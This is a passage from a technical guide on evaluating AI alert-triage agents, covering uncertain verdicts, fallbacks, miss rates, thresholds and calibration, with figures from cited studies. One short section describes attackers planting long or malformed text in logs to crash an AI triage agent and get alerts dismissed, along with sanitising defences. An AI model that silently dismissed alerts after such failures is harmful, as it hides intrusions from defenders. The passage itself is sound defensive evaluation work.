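To limit repetition in its own test set, a team can group related alerts into incidents, sample incidents, and label only a few alerts from each. If it labels 3 of the 60 alerts in an incident, each stands for 20 and must be weighted accordingly when the team calculates a miss rate per alert. The team should also report how many separate incidents the test contains. A test with 300 action-needed alerts from 12 incidents may measure performance on those incidents well, but 12 is a small sample for judging whether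 the system will recognise the next incident.

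## Counting uncertain verdicts and fallbacks

A team has to decide how to count the alerts on which the system reached no decision. The invented month has 318 "uncertain" verdicts and 80 unexpected fallbacks, 398 in total. Only 14 of these alerts needed action, but the miss rate can range from 5.8 to 17.5 percent depending on what happens to those 14.

### Uncertain verdicts and failed runs

Uncertain verdicts and fallbacks need different remedies. A high rate of uncertain verdicts usually means that the system needs better evidence or that its thresholds are too cautious, while a high fallback rate means that something is broken or overloaded.

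*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis about a triage agent tested in a working SOC, describes three ways an investigation can end. The agent may reach a conclusion that the evidence supports, a tool may fail or time may run out, or the tools may work but return too little evidence. Only the third is a true "uncertain" verdict, which WARDEN records as "needs human review".

Each kind of failure can pass for a verdict in its own way:

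| Cause of the fallback | How it can pass for a verdict | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The software closes the alert when time runs out | The time limit and the step that was running |
| Malformed output | The software searches a broken reply for a familiar word and finds "benign" | The raw reply and the error |
| Refusal by the model or its provider's safety filter | An empty reply counts as "nothing suspicious" | Whether the model or the filter refused, and any reason given |
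| Missing data | A blank field counts as zero or normal | The missing source and how long it had been silent |
| Failed tool call | A crashed search returns an empty list, like a search that found nothing | The error message, separate from empty results |

### Planned and unexpected fallbacks

A planned fallback is a default that the designers chose for a known situation, such as sending every alert to a person while a log source is down for maintenance. Only unexpected fallbacks count towards the fallback rate, but the team should log both kinds because an action-needed alert can be missed during either.

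For each fallback, the log should record the cause, the default applied, whether this was by design, who opened the alert, when they opened it and what they decided. Recording only that the alert was "sent to the review queue" isn't enough, because a message about chest pain that someone reads three days later is effectively a miss for the patient.

Some outcomes that look like ordinary verdicts also need a mark in the log. WARDEN closed 9 of its 60 test alerts by matching them to known false positives, without running the full investigation. Counting these as the AI's verdicts would add easy dismissals to its record. AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' improved agent, can investigate an alert for up to three rounds, but it must dismiss or escalate the alert in the last one. A forced verdict can hide an "uncertain" verdict, although every investigation in their main test ended in the first round.

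A backup model may also take over when the usual one is unavailable. Its verdicts are usable, so they aren't fallbacks, but they come from a system the team may never have tested. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with different models on the same 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. It caught 50 attacks with GPT-4.1 and 50 with a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, but only 5 with another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The team should therefore log which model produced each verdict and measure any backup model separately.

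### Four miss rates from the same month

Of the 120 action-needed alerts in the invented month, the system escalated 99, dismissed 7, called 8 uncertain and fell back on 6. These counts can produce four different miss rates:

| Invented month: uncertain and fallback alerts | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person reads both kinds | 7 ÷ 120 | 5.8% |
| The team leaves both kinds out of the count | 7 ÷ 106 | 6.6% |
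| A person reads the uncertain alerts, but the software dismisses the fallbacks | 13 ÷ 120 | 10.8% |
| Nobody reads either kind | 21 ÷ 120 | 17.5% |

The model's verdicts are the same in every row. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't describe any real setup, because a real setup has to send the 14 alerts somewhere. Figures like this often arise by accident, when a test script skips every alert that caused an error.

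Dismissing the fallbacks would save 80 reviews and add six misses, or one miss for every 13 reviews saved. Ignoring the uncertain alerts as well would save another 318 reviews and add eight misses, or one for every 40. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, neither is close to worthwhile. Among the fallbacks, 7.5 percent needed action, more than six times the base rate.

In practice, people may read only part of the queue. If r is the share of uncertain and fallback alerts that someone opens in time, and the reader recognises every action-needed alert, then

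miss rate = (7 + 14 × (1 − r)) ÷ 120.

If analysts get through half of the queue, the miss rate is 11.7 percent. Shadow mode alone can't reveal this problem because people still decide every alert. The team has to calculate the rate for the routing it plans to use, then check whether people open the queued alerts.

### Reporting the uncertain verdicts

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with blurred scans and borderline blood tests. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews the methods for handling it. In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed a table with six cells instead of four, which shows positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for people with and without the disease. In 2013, Shinkins and colleagues added a distinction between valid and invalid inconclusive results. A borderline value is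 valid because it still provides information about the patient, so it stays in the table. An unreadable scan is invalid and goes with the missing results in a separate table, also split by disease status.

This fits triage systems well, with "uncertain" as the valid result and a fallback as the invalid or missing one. A separate column for fallbacks does the job of the second table:

| Invented month | Dismiss | Escalate | Uncertain | Subtotal | Fallback | Total |
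|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Action needed | 7 | 99 | 8 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| No action needed | 9,080 | 416 | 310 | 9,806 | 74 | 9,880 |

A reader can calculate all four miss rates from this table, whichever one the team emphasizes. If reviewers couldn't determine the correct answer for some alerts, the team can add a third row for them, as Schuetz and colleagues did for medical tests.

Such reporting is still uncommon in medicine. Stahlmann and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported inconclusive results and how they handled them. They also report that 40 percent of studies of coronary CT angiography, a heart scan, left inconclusive results out. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness* of the same scan calls leaving them out the least preferred method, because it can bias the results in the test's favour.

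*Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) examined a worst-case rule for unreadable scans. Instead of excluding them, the rule counts each one as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Their conference abstract, *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach* (2012), shows how much this changes the results. A positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1 when unreadable scans were excluded, but by 4.4 under the worst-case rule. A negative scan multiplied the odds by 0.02 and 0.09 respectively, so the odds of disease remaining after a clear scan were more than four times as high under the worst-case rule.

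Worst-case counting may be too harsh a measure of how well the test reads usable scans. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same group's 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data, and its accuracy estimates were close to those obtained by leaving those scans out. A team deciding whether to let a system close alerts still needs to know what will happen to every alert, including the ones the system can't read.

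In the invented month, the worst-case rule gives a miss rate of 17.5 percent and a false positive rate of 8.1 percent (800 of 9,880), but these can't both happen at once. If people read the uncertain and fallback alerts, they see 800 harmless alerts in total, but the miss rate stays at 5.8 percent. If nobody reads them, the miss rate rises to 17.5 percent, but people see only 416 harmless alerts. The worst-case rule is useful for comparing products whose routing is unknown, but a team that knows its own routing should calculate its rates from that routing instead.

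### DeepCase and the alerts it left unscored

How a study counts undecided alerts can change which system ranks higher. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) compares its own system, AACT, with an earlier one, DeepCase. Both learn from analysts' decisions. AACT scores every alert, but DeepCase leaves an alert unscored if its confidence is too low or the alert is too different from its existing groups.

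The comparison used simulated attacks from the same collection that ALERT-BENCH is based on. Each of the two test rounds contained 127,152 alerts. On average, DeepCase left 8,558 of them (6.7 percent) unscored, and 6,389 of those were attacks. An unscored alert was about three times as likely to be an attack as to be harmless.

| System and way of counting | Share of attack alerts caught |
|---|---:|
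| DeepCase, with unscored attacks counted as missed | 67.0% |
| AACT, which scores every alert | 91.0% |
| DeepCase, with unscored alerts left out | 93.2% |

Turcotte and colleagues use the 67.0 percent figure for their main comparison and also report the 93.2 percent figure, which follows the original DeepCase paper's way of counting. They are right that leaving out 6,389 attacks overstates how well DeepCase would perform on its own. But DeepCase wasn't built to run entirely on its own. About 6,725 of the unscored alerts fell into 99 new groups, which analysts could label after reading ten examples from each, or fewer than 1,000 reviews in total. If the labels were right, they would identify many of the unscored attacks.

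If analysts read every unscored alert and recognised the attacks, DeepCase would miss less than 6.8 percent, but they would have to do more than 8,500 extra reviews per round. A fair comparison would give both systems the same number of human reviews and then count the attacks that nobody saw. Tuning DeepCase would also help, since it ran with almost all its settings at their defaults.

### How declining hard cases changes the error rate

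Machine learning researchers call this arrangement, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough, selective prediction. Describing its performance requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of alerts the model decides, and the selective error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. In the invented month, coverage is 9,602 ÷ 10,000, or 96.0 percent, and the selective error rate is (7 + 416) ÷ 9,602, or 4.4 percent.

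Demanding more confidence usually lowers both. A system that decided only the single easiest alert each month would probably never be wrong, and would be useless. A more realistic version of the invented system might return "uncertain" on every low-confidence alert, except where it falls back:

| Invented month | Original system | "Uncertain" on all low-confidence alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 96.0% | 93.2% |
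| Selective error rate | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Misses among decided action-needed alerts | 6.6% (7 of 106) | 2.1% (2 of 94) |
| Miss rate if people read the undecided alerts | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Miss rate if nobody reads them | 17.5% | 23.3% |
| Alerts for people to read, if they read everything not dismissed | 913 | 1,108 |

The new version looks three times as good on the action-needed alerts it decides. It is better overall if people read the alerts it leaves undecided, as the break-even calculation showed, but worse than the original if they don't, because it no longer escalates the seven low-confidence attacks or emergencies that the original recognised. Neither coverage nor the selective error rate measures whether people will read those alerts.

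WARDEN's results show how easily a cautious system can get a high approval rate. It marked 32 of 60 alerts "needs human review", and analysts rated 54 of the 60 analyses (90 percent) as "OK". Because WARDEN decided only 28 alerts, at least 26 of the approved analyses left the decision to a person. Zane reasonably treats handing over a doubtful case as a valid outcome, but the approval rate doesn't show how often WARDEN's decisions were right, especially since analysts chose the alerts and could see the verdicts they were rating.

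Doubt can also come from outside the triage system. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a monitor that runs five other models on the same CT scan and flags cases where they disagree with the main AI. In a test on more than 2,900 scans for bleeding in the skull, the monitor failed to flag a wrong answer in 4 percent of cases. It's unclear from the announcement whether this is 4 percent of all scans or of the wrong answers. If it is 4 percent of all scans, and the main AI were wrong on 8 percent of them, the monitor would have missed half of the main AI's errors.

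Stanford Medicine also reports that the monitor's benefit depended on how common bleeding was. For scans without bleeding, the monitor was worthwhile at the rate typical of emergency departments, but at the lower rates typical of other hospital patients, the extra reviews outweighed the small gain in accuracy. Real attacks are often a much smaller share of security alerts, so a rule for declining cases that works in a test full of attacks may send analysts more alerts than they can review in live use.

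Some methods define "uncertain" statistically, as the range of test values in which positive and negative cases overlap too much to tell apart reliably. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, compares three of them and warns that two can reach high certainty only by excluding large groups of patients. A team should choose the boundaries of this range on one set of alerts and measure the results on another, because otherwise it may draw the range around mistakes it has already seen.

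### Separate rates for action-needed alerts

The fallback rate in the invented month looks harmless until the team calculates it for the alerts that matter:

| Invented month | Uncertain rate | Fallback rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All alerts | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| No action needed | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Action needed | 6.7% | 5.0% |

A team with a target of at most 1 percent fallbacks would pass this system, even though it fails on 1 in 20 action-needed alerts. The failure rate on those alerts could be much higher with the same overall rate of 0.8 percent, because all 80 fallbacks could be action-needed alerts, which would be two thirds of the 120. Since there are only 80 fallbacks, reviewers can label every one.

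Failures will probably concentrate on serious alerts, partly because these can take longer to investigate. WARDEN uses a second AI to challenge its verdict when an alert is severe, ambiguous or potentially high-impact. The 35 investigations with this extra step took 5 minutes 14 seconds on average and up to 8 minutes 43 seconds, while the 16 without it took at most 5 minutes 3 seconds. A time limit just above 5 minutes 3 seconds would have cut off some of the more important investigations but none of the simpler ones.

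*Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of ankle examinations, counted a test as positive if the patient had too much pain or swelling to complete it, on the grounds that this would make a clinician more suspicious of an injury. A failed triage run can deserve the same suspicion, for instance when a log source goes silent just after an odd login.

An attacker may also cause the failure deliberately. Logs can contain text that outsiders wrote, such as a web address or a username, and an extremely long or strangely formatted entry might crash the system. If attackers learned that the software dismisses alerts after a crash, they could easily hide by causing one. WARDEN reduces this risk by cleaning such text and limiting its length before passing it to the model. Sending fallbacks to a person also removes most of the incentive to cause them.

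Fallbacks can also cluster. The invented month averages about 14 alerts an hour, so a single outage of about six hours could produce all 80 fallbacks. That would be more serious than 80 failures scattered over the month, because an entire intrusion could happen while triage was down. The team should therefore report the longest unbroken run of fallbacks as well as the monthly rate.

### Refusals and unusable replies

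Refusals are a particular concern because the content that triggers them can be the reason an alert matters. A security alert may include malicious code or a threatening email. A message to a clinic may describe an overdose or thoughts of suicide. The model may decline to discuss such material, or the provider's safety filter may block the request before it reaches the model or withhold the reply. Routine alerts rarely contain such material, so a test made up mostly of routine alerts could show almost no refusals.

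A refusal rate published for one model is weak evidence of another model's rate, and a provider can change its filter without renaming the model. The team should measure the rate itself, on its own action-needed alerts, with the same provider, account settings and instructions as in live use. It should run each alert several times, since a model may refuse on one run and answer on the next. To test whether a passage caused a refusal, the team can remove it and run the alert again. The team shouldn't remove such passages in live use, because they may be the main evidence of an attack.

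Invalid output is easier to detect because most triage systems require a reply with fixed fields, such as a verdict, a confidence score and a list of reasons. A reply is invalid if a length limit cuts it off, if it omits the verdict, or if its verdict is not on the permitted list, such as "probably fine". AIDA checks each reply against a fixed format before the investigation continues, and any triage system should do the same.

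Many model providers can force a reply into the required format. This prevents malformed replies but not wrong verdicts. If the format permits only "dismiss" and "escalate", a model that would have refused or expressed doubt has to choose one of them. The invalid-output rate then falls to zero, but some of the replies that would have been invalid become misses. A safer format includes "uncertain" as a verdict and a separate field for "unable to assess", with the reason.

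Retries can also hide failures. If a model refuses twice and then returns "dismiss", the log should show all three attempts. A team can reasonably accept a retry after a network error, because the error has nothing to do with the alert's content. After a refusal, sending the alert to a person is safer than asking again until the model produces a verdict.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can also run without errors and return no records. This isn't a fallback, but it leaves the system with little evidence, and the agents in ALERT-BENCH handled it badly. The five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested together missed an attack alert 602 times. In 211 of those investigations (35 percent), none of the agent's searches had returned any records.

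ReAct, a design in which each search result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when it retrieved no records and 30.3 percent when at least one search returned records. More searching could lead it to escalate fewer attacks. It escalated 86.5 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 percent after two empty results.

Treating an empty search as reassuring worked about as well as closing alerts at random. Across the five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Most alerts are harmless, so 937 of these dismissals were correct, but the other 211, or 18.4 percent, were missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.0 percent of all the alerts in the test.

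An empty search result can be useful evidence if the search could have found something. For example, finding no failed logins is informative if the agent searched the right machine at the right time and the log source was working, but not if it mistyped the machine's name or chose the wrong hour. One simple check is to confirm that the search can find a record that must exist, such as the event that raised the alert.

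AIDA records successful, empty and failed searches separately, and it dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or its investigation was sufficiently complete. It always retrieved at least one record before reaching a final decision on an attack alert. At least one search came back empty in 10 of its 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other designs, but those 10 included four of its seven misses. A team should therefore calculate the share of wrong dismissals separately for alerts with an empty search, and send those alerts to people if the share is above the break-even limit.

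### Forcing each failure before launch

A month of shadow mode may not include every kind of failure. For example, all 51 of WARDEN's full investigations finished successfully, so its evaluation provides no evidence about what happens when one fails. Fault injection tests such cases by deliberately causing failures in a copy of the system that can't affect live alerts.

The best alerts for this purpose are action-needed ones that the system normally escalates, such as the 99 in the invented month. If one of them closes during a test, the forced failure is the likely cause. The team should run them through each of these failures:

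| Failure | How to force it |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Delay the model's reply until after the time limit |
| Malformed output | Cut the reply off halfway, remove the verdict, or replace it with "probably fine" |
| Refusal | Replace the reply with a refusal, then with the empty reply or error code that the provider's filter returns |
| Missing data | Delete a field, disconnect a log source, or make its records arrive an hour late |
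| Failed tool call | Make a search return an error, or let its password expire |
| Failure after the verdict | Block the connection that places an escalated alert in the analysts' queue |

In each test, the alert must stay open, the log must show the correct cause and default, and a person must open the alert within the required time. The pass mark should be zero closed alerts. Software tends to handle the same error the same way each time, so an error that closes one alert will probably close others.

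Empty searches need a separate test because the system is still working and can return a verdict. The team makes every search succeed but return nothing, then compares the verdicts with those from normal runs on the same alerts. "Uncertain" and "escalate" are both acceptable, but "dismiss" means that the system treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. In ALERT-BENCH, agents dismissed more attacks after empty searches, but those attacks may also have been harder to recognise. Running this test on alerts that an agent normally escalates would isolate the effect of the empty search.

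The team should repeat the tests after any change to the model, provider, instructions or connected tools. It should also test a complete outage, which affects people as well as software. In the invented month, analysts would normally read 913 alerts, or a little over one an hour. With the model switched off, they would receive about 14 an hour. At ten minutes each, that is more than two hours of work arriving every hour, so an organisation that had cut its triage staff to match the normal load would start falling behind almost immediately.

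## Measuring false positives and choosing the threshold

Many triage systems score each alert before reaching a verdict, giving higher scores to alerts that look more likely to need action. In the simplest design, the software escalates every alert that scores at or above a threshold and dismisses the rest.

Suppose the system in the invented month scores alerts from 0 to 100. The table shows the results of setting a single threshold at different levels. The 80 fallbacks have no score and go to a person, so they count as neither misses nor false positives.

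| Invented month: threshold | Action-needed alerts dismissed | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated | False positive rate | Share of escalations that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8% | 3,806 | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 2.5% | 1,306 | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 7 | 5.8% | 726 | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| 50 | 15 | 12.5% | 416 | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| 70 | 34 | 28.3% | 116 | 1.2% | 40.8% |
| 90 | 64 | 53.3% | 16 | 0.2% | 75.8% |

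Every row uses the same scores. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and a team can reduce both at once only by improving the scores.

The invented system has two thresholds. It dismisses alerts that score below 30, escalates those that score 50 or more, and returns "uncertain" on the 318 in between. It therefore has the seven misses of the third row and the 416 false positives of the fourth, but people have to read 318 extra alerts.

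A team that uses two thresholds can set them separately. Lowering the dismissal threshold from 30 to 20 would prevent four misses and send 584 more alerts to people, or 146 for each miss prevented. Lowering it again to 10 would prevent two more misses and add 1,251 reviews for each. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the threshold should be 20.

A large language model that returns only a verdict also trades off missed threats against false positives, but nobody has chosen the balance. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike, tested several models on 1,000 alerts without training them for the task. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 66.6 percent of the alerts correctly, and a much smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano, classified 65.8 percent correctly. Their accuracy was similar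 even though Opus called 53 percent of the real threats benign, compared with about 33 percent for Nemotron, because Opus recognised far more of the harmless alerts.

### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the share of action-needed alerts that the system escalates against the false positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for perfect scores and about 0.5 for random ones. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen action-needed alert scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

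The invented scores have a high AUC, about 0.97, but this figure is the same for every row of the table, including the one in which the system misses more than half of the cases that matter. The AUC averages performance over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, most of which no team would use.

Two systems with the same AUC can suit opposite jobs. In a hypothetical example, system A scores 80 percent of attacks above every harmless alert but can't tell the other 20 percent from harmless alerts. System B scores every attack above 80 percent of the harmless alerts but can't tell attacks from the remaining 20 percent. Both have an AUC of 0.9. System B is better for dismissing alerts, because it could dismiss 80 percent of the harmless ones without missing any attacks, while system A would miss 16 percent of attacks if it dismissed that many. System A is better for automatic shutdowns,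 because it could act on 80 percent of attacks without a false alarm.

Medical studies of triage rely heavily on the AUC. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage, mostly in emergency departments. They could pool only four, which predicted whether adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and they would expect an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922 in a new setting. They pooled AUCs because most of the studies lacked paired sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold. They conclude that the AUC doesn't establish that AI is better than ordinary triage at the thresholds clinicians would use.

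Ashour and colleagues judged only one of the 14 studies that tested prediction models to have a low risk of bias. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, another review, found AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991 in 14 studies, but no prospective or randomised trials. It warns that the highest AUC may be due to overfitting or data leakage.

Where they had figures for a threshold, Ashour and colleagues estimated that AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits and add 45 to 120 needless escalations. Even the least favourable combination, 12 and 120, is only ten needless escalations for each miss prevented, which most hospitals would accept. These projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is, and they don't show that any hospital has achieved these results. But figures in this form, unlike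 an AUC, let a hospital make a decision.

### The base-rate effect

The invented system wrongly escalates only 4.2 percent of harmless alerts, yet 81 percent of its escalations are wrong. Harmless alerts outnumber action-needed ones by 82 to 1, so a small share of them is still much larger than nearly all of the action-needed ones. The relationship follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of escalations that are right = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

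Here b is the base rate, s is the share of action-needed alerts that the system escalates, and f is the false positive rate. The next table keeps s at 82.5 percent and f at 4.2 percent and varies only b.

| Invented system: base rate | Right escalations per 10,000 alerts | Wrong escalations per 10,000 alerts | Share right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12% | 10 | 421 | 2.3% |
| 1.2% (the invented month) | 99 | 416 | 19.2% |
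| 10% | 825 | 379 | 68.5% |
| 50% | 4,125 | 211 | 95.1% |

A vendor that tested this system on equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts could report that 95 percent of the system's escalations were correct. With the same error rates, about 2 percent would be correct for a customer with a base rate of 0.12 percent. A team should therefore calculate this percentage from its own base rate, provided that the test alerts are as difficult as its own.

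Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how severe the effect can be for detectors that raise security alerts. He imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 2 in 100,000 records are part of an attack. If a detector flagged all of those records and 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others instead, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

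Axelsson also described the reverse effect, in which a detector that never raised an alarm on his network would classify 99.998 percent of the records correctly, much like the program that dismisses every alert.

### How false alarms affect the people who answer them

Axelsson expected people to stop trusting a detector if half of its alarms were false. He relied on research from power stations and other industrial plants because nobody had yet run similar experiments in computer security.

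Hospitals have since provided much evidence. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as blood pressure leaves its normal range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 percent of these alarms were false. Intensive care nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or switched them off, a loss of attention called alarm fatigue.

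In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one intensive care nurse described silencing an alarm without checking if it kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days. Another recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. The alarm had been silenced, so nobody noticed in time. Staff resuscitated the patient, who recovered less well than they had hoped. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the FDA, though that category is broader than alarm fatigue.

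Security teams face similar numbers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that false alarms often make up more than 95 percent of the alarms from intrusion detection systems. It also cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. But it found few controlled experiments on security analysts, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

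If a heavier workload makes analysts overlook even slightly more alerts, it could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the invented month, lowering the dismissal threshold from 20 to 10 would send people two more action-needed alerts, for a total of 119, but they would have to read about 4,000 alerts instead of about 1,500. If the extra work made them overlook an additional 2 percent of the 119, they would miss more action-needed alerts than the lower threshold had added. A team can test for this before launch by hiding the same known action-needed alerts in queues of different lengths and counting how many the analysts recognise.

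### CrowdStrike's 98 percent target

Khanna and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano to reason in writing about a security alert before calling it malicious or benign. A second model, the calibrator, then estimated the chance that the verdict was right. The team used human-labelled alerts from Windows computers. They used eight weeks of alerts for training, the next two weeks for validation (choosing settings), and the following week's 42,686 alerts for the final test.

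The trained system was right on 82.6 percent of the test alerts, which is far too low for closing alerts automatically. Khanna and colleagues therefore looked for thresholds above which its verdicts would be more reliable. Analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98 percent of the closed alerts were benign, and with prioritising alerts as threats if 99 percent of the prioritised alerts were malicious. The researchers set thresholds that met these targets on the validation alerts and applied them unchanged to the test alerts. For comparison, they did the same with a model they had trained to give only a label.

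| High-confidence verdicts | Right in validation | Right in the test | Share of all benign or malicious test alerts covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign, label only | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Benign, with reasoning and calibrator | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Malicious, label only | 99.0% | 98.3% | 34.7% |
| Malicious, with reasoning and calibrator | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |

The threshold for threats worked almost as well in the test as in validation, but the one for closures did not. About 9 in 100 alerts that the reasoning system would have closed were real threats, although the target was at most 2. The paper attributes the higher error rate to differences between the validation and test alerts and recommends regular recalibration.

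CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, the company's summary of the research, presents the 64.8 percent as the test-set result at "98% FP precision", meaning that 98 percent of the closures were right, but that precision comes from validation. The summary also says the reasoning system finds more alerts to act on "at the same high precision" as the label-only model. For closures in the test, however, the label-only model was much more precise. For every 1,000 benign alerts, it would have closed 218 along with about 4 threats, while the reasoning system would have closed 648 along with about 66 threats. The reasoning system would therefore have closed about one more threat for every seven additional benign alerts it closed.

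Even if the system had met the 98 percent target, up to 2 in 100 closed alerts would have been real threats. By the break-even rule, that error rate is acceptable only if missing a threat is no worse than doing 50 reviews. Khanna and colleagues say an analyst spends about an hour on each alert, so 50 reviews take about 50 hours. Some missed threats would do less harm, because the security software may already have blocked them, but a serious intrusion could do far more.

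The 98 percent target allows at most 2 percent of dismissals to be wrong, but it doesn't set a limit on the miss rate, the share of threats that are dismissed. Calculating one from the other requires knowing the mix of alerts. The results for the untrained models imply that about 61 percent of their 1,000 test alerts were threats. If the full test set had the same mix, the reasoning system wrongly dismissed about 4 percent of all threats. If 98 percent of its dismissals had been right and it had dismissed the same number of benign alerts, the miss rate would have been about 0.8 percent. In the invented month, even the program that dismisses every alert would meet the target, despite missing every threat.

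The accuracy of "malicious" verdicts also depends on this mix. If the error rates stayed the same but the base rate were 1.2 percent, as in the invented month, only about 40 percent of the high-confidence threats would be real, instead of 98.9 percent.

### Calibration and written reasoning

A threshold is useful only if the scores rank alerts in the right order. The break-even rule also requires calibrated scores, which a team can check by grouping labelled alerts by score. In the invented month, 4 of the 584 alerts that scored between 20 and 29 (0.7 percent) needed action, as did 50 of the 66 that scored 90 or more (76 percent). The scores rank the alerts well but would be very misleading as percentages.

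The team can fix this by replacing each score with the share of alerts in its group that needed action. This works only if the groups contain enough action-needed alerts to measure that share and the base rate stays the same. If action-needed alerts became ten times rarer, the share in the top group would fall from 76 to about 24 percent.

When a language model answers with a single label, the probability of that label can serve as the score. Khanna and colleagues found that this probability is useless when the model writes out its reasoning first. The model has already written something like "the detection is malicious" before it reaches the label, so the matching label gets a probability close to 100 percent whether the verdict is right or wrong.

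Their calibrator avoids this problem by taking the alert, the reasoning and the verdict as input and outputting "correct" or "incorrect". The confidence score is based on the probability of "correct". An untrained calibrator's scores clustered around 0.73, so no threshold could pick out the reliable verdicts, and the system could close no alerts at the 98 percent target. The researchers had to train the calibrator on the model's own right and wrong answers, using four attempts at each training alert.

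*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that detect unsafe text or answers unsupported by their sources. The researchers compared each model with and without written reasoning. One model trained to detect unsafe text was right 80.6 percent of the time with reasoning and 76.9 percent without. But when they set the threshold to allow false positives on only 1 percent of safe texts, the model caught 13.8 percent of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0 percent without.

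Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, even for wrong answers. In one example, a user asked for a video script about making money with AI tools. The model's probability that this harmless request was unsafe rose from 9 percent at the start of its reasoning to 99 percent at the end. A strict threshold can't remove such errors without also removing many correct detections.

The effect didn't hold on questions about Covid-19, where the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6 percent of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6 percent without it, again with 1 percent false positives. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2 percent. Across all six sets of questions, the averaged scores caught 58.0 percent, compared with 39.2 percent with reasoning and 51.8 percent without it.

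Asking a model to state its confidence as a number usually works worse than using the probability it assigns to the label. QwQ-32B's stated confidence caught 10.0 percent of unsafe texts without reasoning and 15.5 percent with it, compared with 30.6 and 16.8 percent using the label's probability. On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at this threshold. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models state too few distinct values to allow fine adjustment of the threshold. A buyer should therefore ask how a triage product produces the confidence score it displays.

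The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps at strict thresholds. If 61 percent of the CrowdStrike test alerts were malicious, both systems in that study wrongly flagged about 0.9 percent of benign alerts at the threshold for threats. At that false positive rate, the reasoning system caught 53.0 percent of threats and the label-only model caught 34.7 percent. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the trained calibrator, which Chegini and colleagues didn't test. Their results also concern false positives, so they apply most directly to escalations that trigger an automatic action. For dismissals, the relevant measure is how many harmless texts a model can clear at a very low miss rate, which they didn't report.

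### Fixing the threshold before measuring

A team has to choose the threshold using one set of labelled alerts and measure the error rates on another, as with the boundaries of the uncertain range. Otherwise, it can get a measured miss rate of zero by placing the threshold just below the lowest-scoring action-needed alert in the set. If the set contains n action-needed alerts with different scores, the expected miss rate at that threshold on new alerts of the same kind is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or about 5 percent for 20 alerts and 0.8 percent for 120.

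The drop from 98.0 to 90.8 percent in the CrowdStrike study shows how misleading results on the first set can be, even with 59,162 validation alerts. The researchers had also used those alerts to choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflated the result further. Measuring on a later period reflects both this effect and changes in the alerts from one week to the next, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

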